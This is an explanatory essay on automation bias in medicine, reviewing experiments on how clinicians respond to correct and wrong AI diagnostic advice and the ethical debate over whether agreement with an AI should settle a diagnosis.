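In the standard experiment, researchers give clinicians a series of cases with advice from an AI, or advice they say is from one, and make some of the advice wrong. They then count the clinicians' errors on the cases with wrong advice. This count alone can't measure automation bias, because some clinicians would have been wrong anyway. Suppose 50 of 100 radiologists give the AI's wrong answer for a scan. If 45 of 100 similar radiologists give the same answer without seeing the AI's, the AI misled about five people, but if only five do, it misled about 45.

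The best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), has no such comparison. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

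| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes and years of experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, which also reports that the researchers acknowledged they did not compare the results with unaided reading.

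For the inexperienced radiologists, the gap of about 60 percentage points between the last two columns combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. The results don't show how much each contributed. If these radiologists would have been right on 70% of the mammograms unaided, correct advice raised their accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowered it by 50. If they would have been right on 40%, the effects were 40 and 20 points. Radiologists also had to choose the exact category to be scored as correct, so some of the errors might have made little difference to a woman's care.

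In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues compared flawed AI advice with sound advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). They recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included practice in judging its output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional access to ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional references.

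Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registration, as given by MedPath, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three other physicians, who didn't know which group anyone was in, scored the answers. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

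Those averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors did not affect scores on those cases, the loss on the other three was about 28 points, twice the average. These physicians had taken the course and were free to ignore the AI, but wrong advice still lowered their scores compared with correct advice. The trial can't show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice, because every physician had access to AI. A group without AI might also have scored about 73%.

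*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classifies findings from simulated reading experiments and from trials without the necessary comparison as a "signal" that needs further testing. That seems fair to both of these experiments. They show that wrong advice can influence doctors, including trained ones, but not how many errors it caused.

### The same scans with and without AI

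Researchers can measure how an AI affects readers' decisions by having the same people read the same images with and without it. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham did this with 10 mammogram readers, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). The readers assessed the mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. The 60 mammograms in the analysis included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly flagged.

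On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. These misses are omission errors, and the readers could find most of these cancers by themselves. Eye tracking gave a partial explanation, as readers using the AI fixed their gaze on slightly fewer points per second in these images (0.44 against 0.47) and spent slightly less time on each.

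By contrast, the readers raised fewer false alarms with the AI on healthy mammograms that it had marked. Their specificity on these rose from 21% to 39%. The AI shows a score beside each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. On one healthy mammogram, six of the 10 readers marked a suspicious area when reading unaided. Only two did so with the AI, which had marked three areas but scored none of them above 35 out of 100. The order of the readings could also explain both the drop in false alarms and the rise in missed cancers. Everyone read unaided first, and if the readers had become less willing to call women back by the second round, they would have raised fewer false alarms and missed more cancers.

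False alarms did mislead inexperienced radiologists in another experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans. The radiologists read each scan with and without AI, at least four weeks apart and in varying order. On 10 of the scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

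The three least experienced radiologists rated the marked artery as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only seven of 30 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the AI and nine times without it. The three most experienced radiologists rated the artery as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI. For the three in between, the number fell from 18 to 14 with the AI, which could be due to chance. With three people in each group, one unusually trusting or sceptical radiologist could change the result considerably.

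The inexperienced radiologists also benefited the most from the AI, finding 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Many hospitals would accept some needless MRI scans to miss fewer aneurysms, because a missed aneurysm can be fatal.

### When the AI makes its own mistakes

Errors that researchers plant may not resemble the errors an AI makes by itself. An AI is often wrong because a case is misleading, and the same case may also mislead the doctor. A researcher may plant a wrong answer that few doctors would have reached alone, in which case nearly every doctor who gives that answer got it from the AI.

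Cusacovich and colleagues studied an AI's own errors. Thirteen family doctors each spoke to 20 simulated patients voiced by a language model. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to all 260 consultations and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only 140 of them, chosen at random. The software also stored the hidden suggestions, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestion.

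| | Doctor's first diagnosis matched a visible suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis matched a hidden suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| AI right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| All consultations | 102 of 140 (73%) | 66 of 120 (55%) |

When the AI was wrong, doctors matched its answer about 17 percentage points more often if they saw its suggestion. The 95% confidence interval, adjusted for differences between doctors and cases, runs from 3 points lower to 37 points higher, so the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a large one. If the 17-point estimate is right, about 60 of every 100 doctors would have avoided the AI's mistake on their own, and seeing the suggestion led 17 of those 60 to make it.

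Seeing a correct suggestion raised the share of doctors who gave that diagnosis by about 18 percentage points, almost exactly as much as seeing a wrong one. By this measure, the doctors gave correct and wrong suggestions the same weight. Their accuracy still improved overall because the AI was right more often than not. With the AI, the adjusted chance that one of a doctor's three diagnoses was correct rose from 62% to 75%.

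The harm appears in the consultations where the AI was wrong. We can infer from the totals that the doctor's first diagnosis was right in 14 of 47 such consultations when the AI's suggestion was hidden, but in only 6 of 51 when it was visible. The numbers are small, but they are what we would expect if some doctors gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

The researchers chose difficult cases and barred the doctors from using reference works. The AI was wrong in 38% of the consultations, more often than one would expect of current models with ordinary patients. A simulated patient also can't show pain or hesitation as a real one might. One of the three researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

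The harm from automation bias also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If an AI is wrong on 5% of cases, and seeing its wrong answers leads an extra 17% of doctors to adopt them, the AI causes an error in about 0.05 × 0.17 ≈ 0.9% of cases, or roughly one in 120. This estimate is rough because doctors may trust a more accurate AI more and check it less.

There are few figures from ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated readings of heart tracings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. Some of those clinicians might have misread the tracing on their own. Only two of the 45 studies reviewed in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues,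 2026) took place in real clinical settings. Doctors may behave differently when a patient could be hurt. *Do as AI say*, an earlier experiment on physicians' use of advice, acknowledges that a web-based test can't fully capture that risk.

### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

Doctors sometimes find out what happened to their patients, and they could use this to discover that an AI is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether they do. Physicians decided whether to give an invented drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

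The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In an experiment with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points in every group. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

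| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when they chose whom to treat, and they still believed the labels after 60 patients. In the experiment with the effective drug, they rated the AI's reliability 3.65 out of 5 on average. Vinas and colleagues did not ask for this rating in the other experiment.

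Following the labels also left the physicians with little evidence of what would have happened without the drug. With the effective drug, the average physician treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only three untreated for comparison. In both experiments, the ratings for this group were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have judged the drug by how many treated patients recovered, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway.

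Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have been sensible to trust the labels. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and doctors normally work with tested classifications. Even exact records would have given them only weak evidence about the labels. With 27 treated patients under one label and 17 under the other, the two recovery rates would differ by 14 points or more by chance about a third of the time, so a physician with exact records could reasonably have kept some belief in the labels.

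This defence doesn't explain why physicians in that experiment believed the useless drug worked. On average, they each left about 25 patients untreated, and most of those patients recovered.

It is also unclear how much it mattered that the labels came from an AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, using labels they did not attribute to an AI. The physicians might have trusted labels from a laboratory or a senior colleague just as much. The researchers recruited the physicians online and took their word that they were doctors.

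Clinicians can lose trust in an AI when they can check its output themselves. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 94 qualified and student radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes interpret them. The AI was right on only 12 of 21 examinations, and each participant saw three of the 21. They answered first, then saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the AI, and finally its diagnosis. Their trust fell during the session, although nobody told them the correct answers. They knew how to read an X-ray, whereas no physician knew anything about the invented disease. Even so, the AI's feedback did not improve their accuracy on the examinations it got wrong.

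### Experience and knowledge

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice. In both the mammogram and the aneurysm experiments, the most experienced radiologists did best when the AI was wrong, though in the mammogram experiment they were still right in less than half of those cases. Confidence may partly explain the difference. The inexperienced radiologists rated the supposed AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of 10 and their own skill at two.

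The wider evidence on expertise is mixed. A review by Jackson and colleagues found 10 studies of how expertise affected clinicians' decisions with AI. Experts followed the AI less often than others did in five of these studies, and there was no clear relationship in the other five. Only two studies in the review reported directly that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

In the largest recent experiment, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians on skin disease. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, and the AI was wrong on two. The AI raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% overall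 but lowered it on those two.

The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a short list to choose from. Their accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians caught the AI's errors.

The data don't clearly support that conclusion. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed the AI, but their accuracy stays the same. To detect this, researchers would have to count how often physicians gave the AI's specific wrong answer, as Cusacovich and colleagues did.

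Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were right only on photographs that the AI got right. This measure has a similar weakness, because someone who is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of missing both of two photographs without any influence from an AI. When 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians, a larger share of them counted as deferential. The students may have trusted the AI more, or they may have known less about skin disease.

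The result for the public is more reliable, because their accuracy started at 70% and so had room to fall. Wrong advice most easily misled the participants whom the researchers classed as deferential, who also most needed help. Before they saw the AI's answers, they were right on 65.8% of photographs, compared with 72.5% for the others.

### Explanations

Developers often add explanations to an AI's output so that users can judge when to trust it. Xu and colleagues compared a prediction shown with only the AI's confidence to three kinds of explanation. The table shows how each changed the public's accuracy, in percentage points.

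| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the areas that influenced the AI | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped participants more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. The written explanations seem to have made participants more willing to follow the AI without making them better at spotting its errors. In one case, the language model justified a wrong diagnosis of melanoma by pointing out that the two halves of a harmless mole didn't match. The explanation was plausible, and someone without medical training had no way to know that mismatched halves don't prove melanoma.

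Written explanations still produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points, because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 photographs. At these rates, they would do more harm than good if the AI were right less than 61% of the time (21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1)). The threshold for a bare prediction is 63%, so the average result depends more on the AI's accuracy than on the choice of explanation.

Zewe reports that the physicians gained most from the prediction alone and least from the written explanation, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Written explanations also seemed to make physicians defer more to the AI when they saw its answer before giving their own.

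Other research doesn't settle whether explanations help. Of 13 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues, five found that explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI, six found no effect and two found that they made it worse. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, a poor explanation lowered their trust in a wrong recommendation. Whether an explanation helps or misleads clinicians probably depends on whether it gives them something they can check or merely reads well.

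### Difficult cases and time pressure

In the Madrid consultations, the AI seemed to help most on hard cases. It raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest quarter. This makes sense, since the AI can't improve on a diagnosis that would already be correct, but it can mislead the doctor.

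But both figures are probably exaggerated. Cusacovich and colleagues rated a case as hard if the doctors without AI did badly on it in the same experiment. Each case had only a few consultations, so some cases would have gone badly, and others well, by chance. Even if AI had no effect, the unlucky cases would appear to improve with it and the lucky ones would appear to get worse. The same problem affects their finding that the least accurate doctors gained the most.

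These experiments provide little evidence on whether time pressure makes people check an AI less, because none of them set out to vary the time available. In Madrid, the AI's benefit appeared smaller when doctors had completed more consultations in the previous two hours, though this could be chance. Consultations with the AI also took about 11% longer, so checking its suggestions, or at least reading them, takes time.

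The radiologists who looked for aneurysms took an average of 136 seconds per scan with the AI, down from 179 without it. They may have saved time because the AI directed them to the right place, or because they looked less carefully elsewhere. Some told the researchers that having the AI's results encouraged complacency. Many also assumed that the manufacturer had designed the AI to miss as little as possible, and they worried little about aneurysms it might not have marked.

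### Rejecting advice that is right

Doctors can also ignore an AI that is right. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians access to GPT-4, now an old model, and others only conventional resources. According to Sánchez, the physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. The physicians with access to it could have scored much higher by using its answers more, although some may have failed to ask it the right questions.

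The clinical officers in the Kenyan trial also completely followed few of the AI's red alerts, although physicians judged most of the alerts sound. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that about three-quarters of studies on the subject find "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. The tendency is strongest in highly trained experts. The experience that helps doctors resist wrong advice may therefore also lead them to reject good advice.

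Whether a doctor makes more mistakes by rejecting correct advice or by accepting wrong advice depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose a doctor is right on 75 of 100 cases and an AI on 90, and both are right on 70. The AI alone is right on 20 cases and the doctor alone on five. If the doctor can't tell who is right and follows the AI in 60% of each group, the final answer is correct in 70 + 12 + 2 = 84 cases. The doctor gets eight cases wrong by rejecting correct advice and three by accepting wrong advice.

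Now suppose the AI is right on only 75 cases. Both are right on 60, and each is right on 15 that the other gets wrong. The same doctor gets six cases wrong by rejecting correct advice and nine by accepting wrong advice, and is no more accurate than without the AI. As AI systems improve, rejecting correct advice is likely to become the more common error, though not always the more serious one, since a single missed cancer may matter more than several needless tests.

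If a hospital tells its doctors to be more sceptical of AI, they will follow wrong advice less often but reject correct advice more often. Jackson and colleagues recommend aiming instead for "appropriate trust", in which clinicians accept advice only when they have good reason to. Researchers have started to look for ways to achieve this. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), for example, describes a trial of prompts to physicians.

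### What an acceptance rate measures

A doctor's acceptance of an AI's suggestion is evidence that the suggestion is correct only if doctors accept correct suggestions more often than wrong ones. So if doctors at a hospital accept 90% of an AI's suggestions, that does not by itself show that experts have endorsed the AI 90% of the time. The table shows four groups of doctors who each receive 1,000 AI suggestions, 900 of them correct.

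| Doctors | Correct suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Acceptance rate | Chance that an accepted suggestion is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 100% | 90% |
| Accept at random | 540 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 90% |
| Catch some errors | 855 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 91.5% | 93.4% |
| Catch most errors | 855 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 86.5% | 98.8% |

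Neither the group with the highest acceptance rate nor the group with the lowest improves on the AI's own accuracy. The doctors who accept 86.5% of the suggestions provide the most useful check, but nobody could tell that from the acceptance rate. A good AI makes so few wrong suggestions that the acceptance rate depends mostly on how doctors treat the correct ones.

In the Madrid consultations, seeing the AI's suggestion accounted for about a quarter of the acceptance rate. The doctors' first diagnosis matched the AI's in 73% of consultations when they could see its suggestion and in 55% when they couldn't. At the 55% rate, about 77 of the 102 matches with visible suggestions would have occurred anyway, and the other 25 or so came from seeing the suggestion. Agreement rose by 18 percentage points, while the share of correct first diagnoses rose by less than six, from 51% to 56%.

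In this experiment, when the doctor and the AI agreed, they were right about equally often whether the doctor could see the AI's suggestion (72%) or not (71%). The AI's suggestions were right in a little over 60% of all consultations, so agreement raised the chance of a correct answer by only about 10 percentage points in both cases. Even without seeing the suggestions, doctors made so many of the same mistakes as the AI that their agreement was weak evidence.

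Doctors may also act on a suggestion they don't believe. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI's finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Another said referring doctors become uneasy when they learn of such a finding, so a radiologist who disagrees with the AI has to justify the disagreement. A hospital's records would show the follow-up scan as an accepted suggestion, with no sign of the radiologist's doubt.

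Jackson and colleagues found 18 studies that measured what clinicians did with an AI's advice. The most common measure, used in eight studies, was how often the clinician and the AI agreed. Only two studies measured how often clinicians agreed with the AI when it was wrong. A hospital could estimate the effect of its own system by hiding the AI's suggestions in a random sample of cases, as in Madrid, and checking the diagnoses later, but this would withhold advice that might have helped some of those patients.

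## Should agreement with an AI settle a diagnosis?

Doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis often ask a colleague for a second opinion. If they ask an AI instead and it reaches the same diagnosis, they have to decide whether to act on it or also ask someone else. Ethicists disagree about which they should do, and the answer depends largely on how often doctors and AI systems make the same mistake.

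### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a "rule of disagreement" in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. Under this rule, a doctor need do nothing more if the AI confirms their diagnosis, but should consult another physician if the AI contradicts it.

The argument begins with how two doctors settle a dispute. Both have the same evidence and similar training, so each should become less confident after learning that the other disagrees. They then compare reasons until one persuades the other or both decide that the patient needs more tests. The doctor in charge makes the final decision and can explain it.

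An AI can't discuss a disagreement over a diagnosis with a doctor, according to Kempt and Nagel. Software can show which features of an image affected the result, but the doctor still has to work out why they mattered. The doctor can't show where the AI went wrong when overruling it, or justify the new diagnosis when deferring to it. Kempt and Nagel compare this to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with a diagnosis and then dies before explaining why. They argue that the doctor shouldn't simply adopt the dead colleague's view, because nobody could give reasons for it or take responsibility for it, as a living colleague could.

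Kempt and Nagel hold that a doctor is justified in going ahead when the AI agrees, even if the diagnosis is wrong. This may be a fair way to assign blame, since a doctor who checked with a reliable source has not been careless. But a patient with the wrong diagnosis may still get the wrong treatment.

Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule gives up some of the benefits of AI. A doctor still has to diagnose every patient first, so the AI saves only the time of the colleague who would have confirmed the diagnosis. The rule also does not help places without doctors, where Kempt and Nagel think the need for care could justify letting laypeople use a diagnostic AI.

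### Why agreement may need a reason too

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that a doctor needs a reason to trust agreement as well. Two judges can reach the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence. Suppose a doctor suspects melanoma because a mole has an irregular border, and an AI flags the photograph because a surgeon has drawn on the skin beside the mole. The answers match, but the AI's answer gives the doctor no further evidence of melanoma. A doctor could discover such a mistake by asking a colleague for their reasons, but usually couldn't discover it in an AI.

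Jongsma and Sand argue that if a disagreement needs another physician because the AI's reasoning is hidden, then agreement needs one too. Every case would then require a second opinion from a human, and the AI would make diagnosis slower. They offer this as a reason to reject the rule of disagreement, and prefer AI systems that doctors can interpret. They also want doctors to learn to notice when a system's accuracy declines or its data are poor.

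Their reply reveals a tension in the original argument. Kempt and Nagel don't think a good track record justifies adopting the AI's answer when it disagrees with a doctor, yet a track record is the main reason to count its agreement as confirmation. Their distinction between agreement and disagreement is mostly about who can take responsibility for the decision, so it doesn't show that an agreed diagnosis is safe to act on.

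However, Jongsma and Sand may be asking for too much. A thermometer provides no reasons for its readings either, but doctors trust it because others have tested it. If a hospital knew that its doctors and its AI were right in 99% of the cases on which they agreed, it would have good reason to rely on their agreement, even if nobody could explain the AI's answers. Jongsma and Sand come close to accepting this for simple visual tasks such as recognising skin cancer, where they find hidden reasoning less worrying.

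### How often doctors and AI are wrong together

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, argue that the dispute depends on how common false confirmation is, where the doctor and the AI agree on a wrong diagnosis. Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguishes this from two other errors that can remain after a doctor consults an AI. In a true conflict error, the AI is right but the doctor keeps a wrong diagnosis. In a false conflict error, the doctor is right at first but adopts the AI's wrong diagnosis. The rule of disagreement would send cases with either kind of conflict to another physician, but never cases of false confirmation.

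*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (Maron, Utikal and colleagues, 2020) provides early figures for all three. Twelve dermatologists at German university hospitals each classified 100 images as melanoma or a harmless mole. They first answered alone, and later saw the images again with their earlier answer, the AI's answer and the AI's confidence. Biopsies had established the correct diagnosis for every lesion.

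| First answers | Share of images | Dermatologist then switched | Errors left per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55% | 0% | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 27% | 46% | 15 (true conflict) |
| Only the dermatologist right | 10% | 39% | 4 (false conflict) |
| Both wrong | 8% | 1% | 8 (false confirmation) |

The dermatologists and the AI agreed on 63% of images, and about one in eight of those shared answers was wrong. Such errors can occur without a common bias. The dermatologists were wrong on 35% of images and the AI on 18%, so if their errors had been unrelated, both would still have been wrong on about 6% of all images.

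When the AI disagreed, the dermatologists did reconsider, although they gave up right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. But when the AI made the same mistake as they had, they almost never reconsidered, and their average confidence in the wrong answer rose from 62% to 70% after they saw the AI's answer.

Yet the AI's on-screen confidence could have served as a warning, since it averaged 36% when the AI and the human reader were both wrong and 75% when both were right. A hospital could therefore ask for another reader when an AI agrees with low confidence, which would catch some false confirmations without sending every case to a colleague. Kempt and Nagel allow for something like this when they say in passing that a confirming answer should come with sufficiently high confidence. This approach would work only for an AI whose confidence tracks its accuracy as well as this one's did.

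These figures are old, and the AI was much weaker than current systems. Doctors had found all of the lesions suspicious enough to biopsy, and half were melanomas, so the images were harder to diagnose than those in an ordinary clinic. Seeing their earlier answers may also have encouraged the dermatologists to stick to them.

Rosenbacke reports an experiment in which 11 physicians made 330 diagnoses of ear infections in children. False confirmations accounted for over two-thirds of all errors, compared with about 30% in the dermatology survey. But a large share can be a sign that doctors are using the AI well. If the dermatologists had always recognised who was right in a disagreement, only the eight shared errors would have remained, and false confirmations would have been 100% of the total. The share of agreed diagnoses that are wrong is a better guide to whether agreement should settle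 a case.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also report simulations in which false confirmation substantially reduces diagnostic accuracy. The harm comes from losing a check that might have caught the doctor's mistake, such as a colleague's opinion, so its size depends on how good that check would have been. False confirmation can't reduce accuracy below what the doctor would achieve alone, because the doctor was already wrong.

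### Three policies on the same images

The dermatology figures also allow a rough test of the rival positions. In every 100 images, the dermatologists were right on 65 alone and on 74 after seeing the AI's answer. Under the rule of disagreement, a second dermatologist would settle the 37 disputed images. If the second dermatologist were right on 65% of those, the total would be 79. That rate is probably optimistic, since the first dermatologist was right on only 10 of the 37. If the second were right on half, the total would be about 74, the same as when the first dermatologist sees the AI's answer and decides alone.

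Always following the AI would have given 82 correct answers, so in this survey the rule of disagreement would have protected accountability but reduced accuracy. However, the comparison favors the AI because its test images came from the same archive as its training images. Maron and colleagues expect it to do worse on images from other sources.

Neither policy would correct the eight shared errors. Jongsma and Sand's argument would require another dermatologist to read the 63 images on which the AI and the first dermatologist agreed, which might catch some of these errors. A reader with 65% accuracy would dispute about five of the eight wrong answers, but also about 19 of the 55 right ones. Someone would then have to settle about 24 new disputes, perhaps by biopsy, to correct about five errors. That might be worthwhile for a cancer as dangerous as melanoma, but not for a minor rash.

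### The same agreement from a better or worse doctor

Rosenbacke and two colleagues reanalysed data from a later melanoma study with 109 clinicians and an AI that explained its answers. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) responded in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*. They agreed that the three errors matter but added a fourth, in which the clinician and the AI are both right and the clinician then switches to a wrong answer. They also wanted researchers to count the four ways a case can end correctly. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a lung cancer study, uses all eight categories.

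Wies and colleagues published counts from 1,508 diagnoses that show, for clinicians of different ability, how often a shared first answer was wrong.

| Clinicians | Shared first answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 15 most accurate | 166 | 13 (8%) |
| All 109 | 1,003 | 150 (15%) |
| 20 least accurate | 144 | 41 (28%) |

Wies and colleagues grouped the clinicians by how accurate they were in this study, so luck probably exaggerates the difference. But some difference is inevitable, because a doctor who makes more mistakes gives the AI more mistakes to confirm. An AI's agreement is therefore least reliable for the least accurate doctors, who most need a second opinion. The rule of disagreement treats a confirmed diagnosis the same way whether a trainee or a leading specialist made it.

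Clinicians kept 131 of the 150 wrong answers that matched the AI's. They also changed 58 of the 853 right answers that matched, which the AI's advice can hardly explain. At least two weeks passed between readings, and people often judge the same image differently on another day. The same variation may explain some of the 19 matching errors that clinicians corrected.

The two sides disagreed about which clinicians benefit from the AI. Wies and colleagues confirmed that the most accurate clinicians did worse with it, with wrong answers rising from 26 to 38 out of 205. Some of that rise may be regression to the mean, and eight of the 20 right answers these clinicians abandoned matched the AI's advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues had said that the AI helped the least accurate clinicians eliminate true conflict errors, in which a clinician rejects correct advice. Wies and colleagues replied that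 these clinicians still rejected correct advice in 52 of 104 cases, though their wrong answers fell from 145 to 99 out of 272.

Rosenbacke's thesis also concludes that false conflict errors, in which clinicians give up a right answer because the AI disagrees, cancelled most of the gain from correct advice. By the counts in the reply, these errors cancelled about a third of the gain. Clinicians corrected 199 wrong answers when the AI was right and gave up 64 right answers when it was wrong.

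### When doctors accept or reject the advice

More recent evidence makes deferring to the AI look better. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnose 100 images of the eardrum, first alone and three months later with an AI's answers. Their unaided diagnoses differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings.

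| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis differed from the AI's | 76 of 300 | 187 of 500 | 236 of 500 | 499 of 1,300 |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 66% | 84% | 80% | 79% |
| Right after accepting | 96% | 97% | 95% | 96% |
| Right after rejecting | 42% | 47% | 17% | 32% |

The clinicians ended up right in 412 of the 499 disagreements. If they had always accepted the AI's answer, they would have been right in at least 434. The rule of disagreement would have sent all 499 to another physician, including almost half of the junior residents' readings. Without help, even the professors were right on only 79% of images, while the AI was right on 95%, so a professor called in to settle a dispute might easily have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

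False confirmations, in which the clinician's first answer was the same wrong answer the AI gave, were also rare. The AI was wrong on five images, which accounted for 65 of the 1,300 readings. Clinicians whose first answer differed from the AI's later accepted its wrong answer in 16 of those readings and correctly rejected it in 33. At most, the remaining 16 were false confirmations, which is 2% of the 801 readings in which the first answers matched.

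This is close to a best case because of how Yi and colleagues chose the images. Two ear specialists labelled each image independently, and the researchers discarded every image on which the specialists disagreed, without recording how many. Those were probably the images most likely to mislead both a doctor and an AI. The specialists' agreed label also served as the reference standard, so if the AI made the same mistake as the specialists, its answer was counted as correct.

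Clinicians spent a median of only three seconds per image, both with and without the AI. They all worked unaided first, so some of the improvement may have come from experience gained over the three months. Yi and colleagues have good evidence that clinicians should have accepted more of this AI's advice on clear images, but the study can't show what they should do with unclear ones.

### When disagreement is useful

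Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, think it is a mistake to look for a single rule for handling such disagreement. They find that each of three general policies (deferring to the AI, overruling it or asking another physician) can be right in some cases. All three policies require one side to prevail, when the disagreement may be a sign of real uncertainty.

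Pozzi and colleagues describe a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A hypothetical AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without drugs. Asking a colleague could delay urgent treatment, and the colleague might recommend a third option. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the doctor could instead take the AI's advice as a reason to reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners.

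The best response depends on why the AI and the doctor disagree. The AI may have only the scan, while the doctor has also seen that the patient is stable. They may have the same evidence but weigh the patient's earlier bleeding differently, so a specialist or another test could help. Or they may differ over which risk is worse, and then the patient should have a say. Consulting another physician makes sense in the second case but often wouldn't resolve the other two.

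This is a useful correction to a debate that had mostly considered yes-or-no diagnoses. But a compromise between two opinions can still be wrong. A short course of blood thinners could cause bleeding and might also fail to treat the clot. And if a doctor and an AI disagree about whether a mole is a melanoma, one of them is wrong, so a biopsy is more useful than a compromise.

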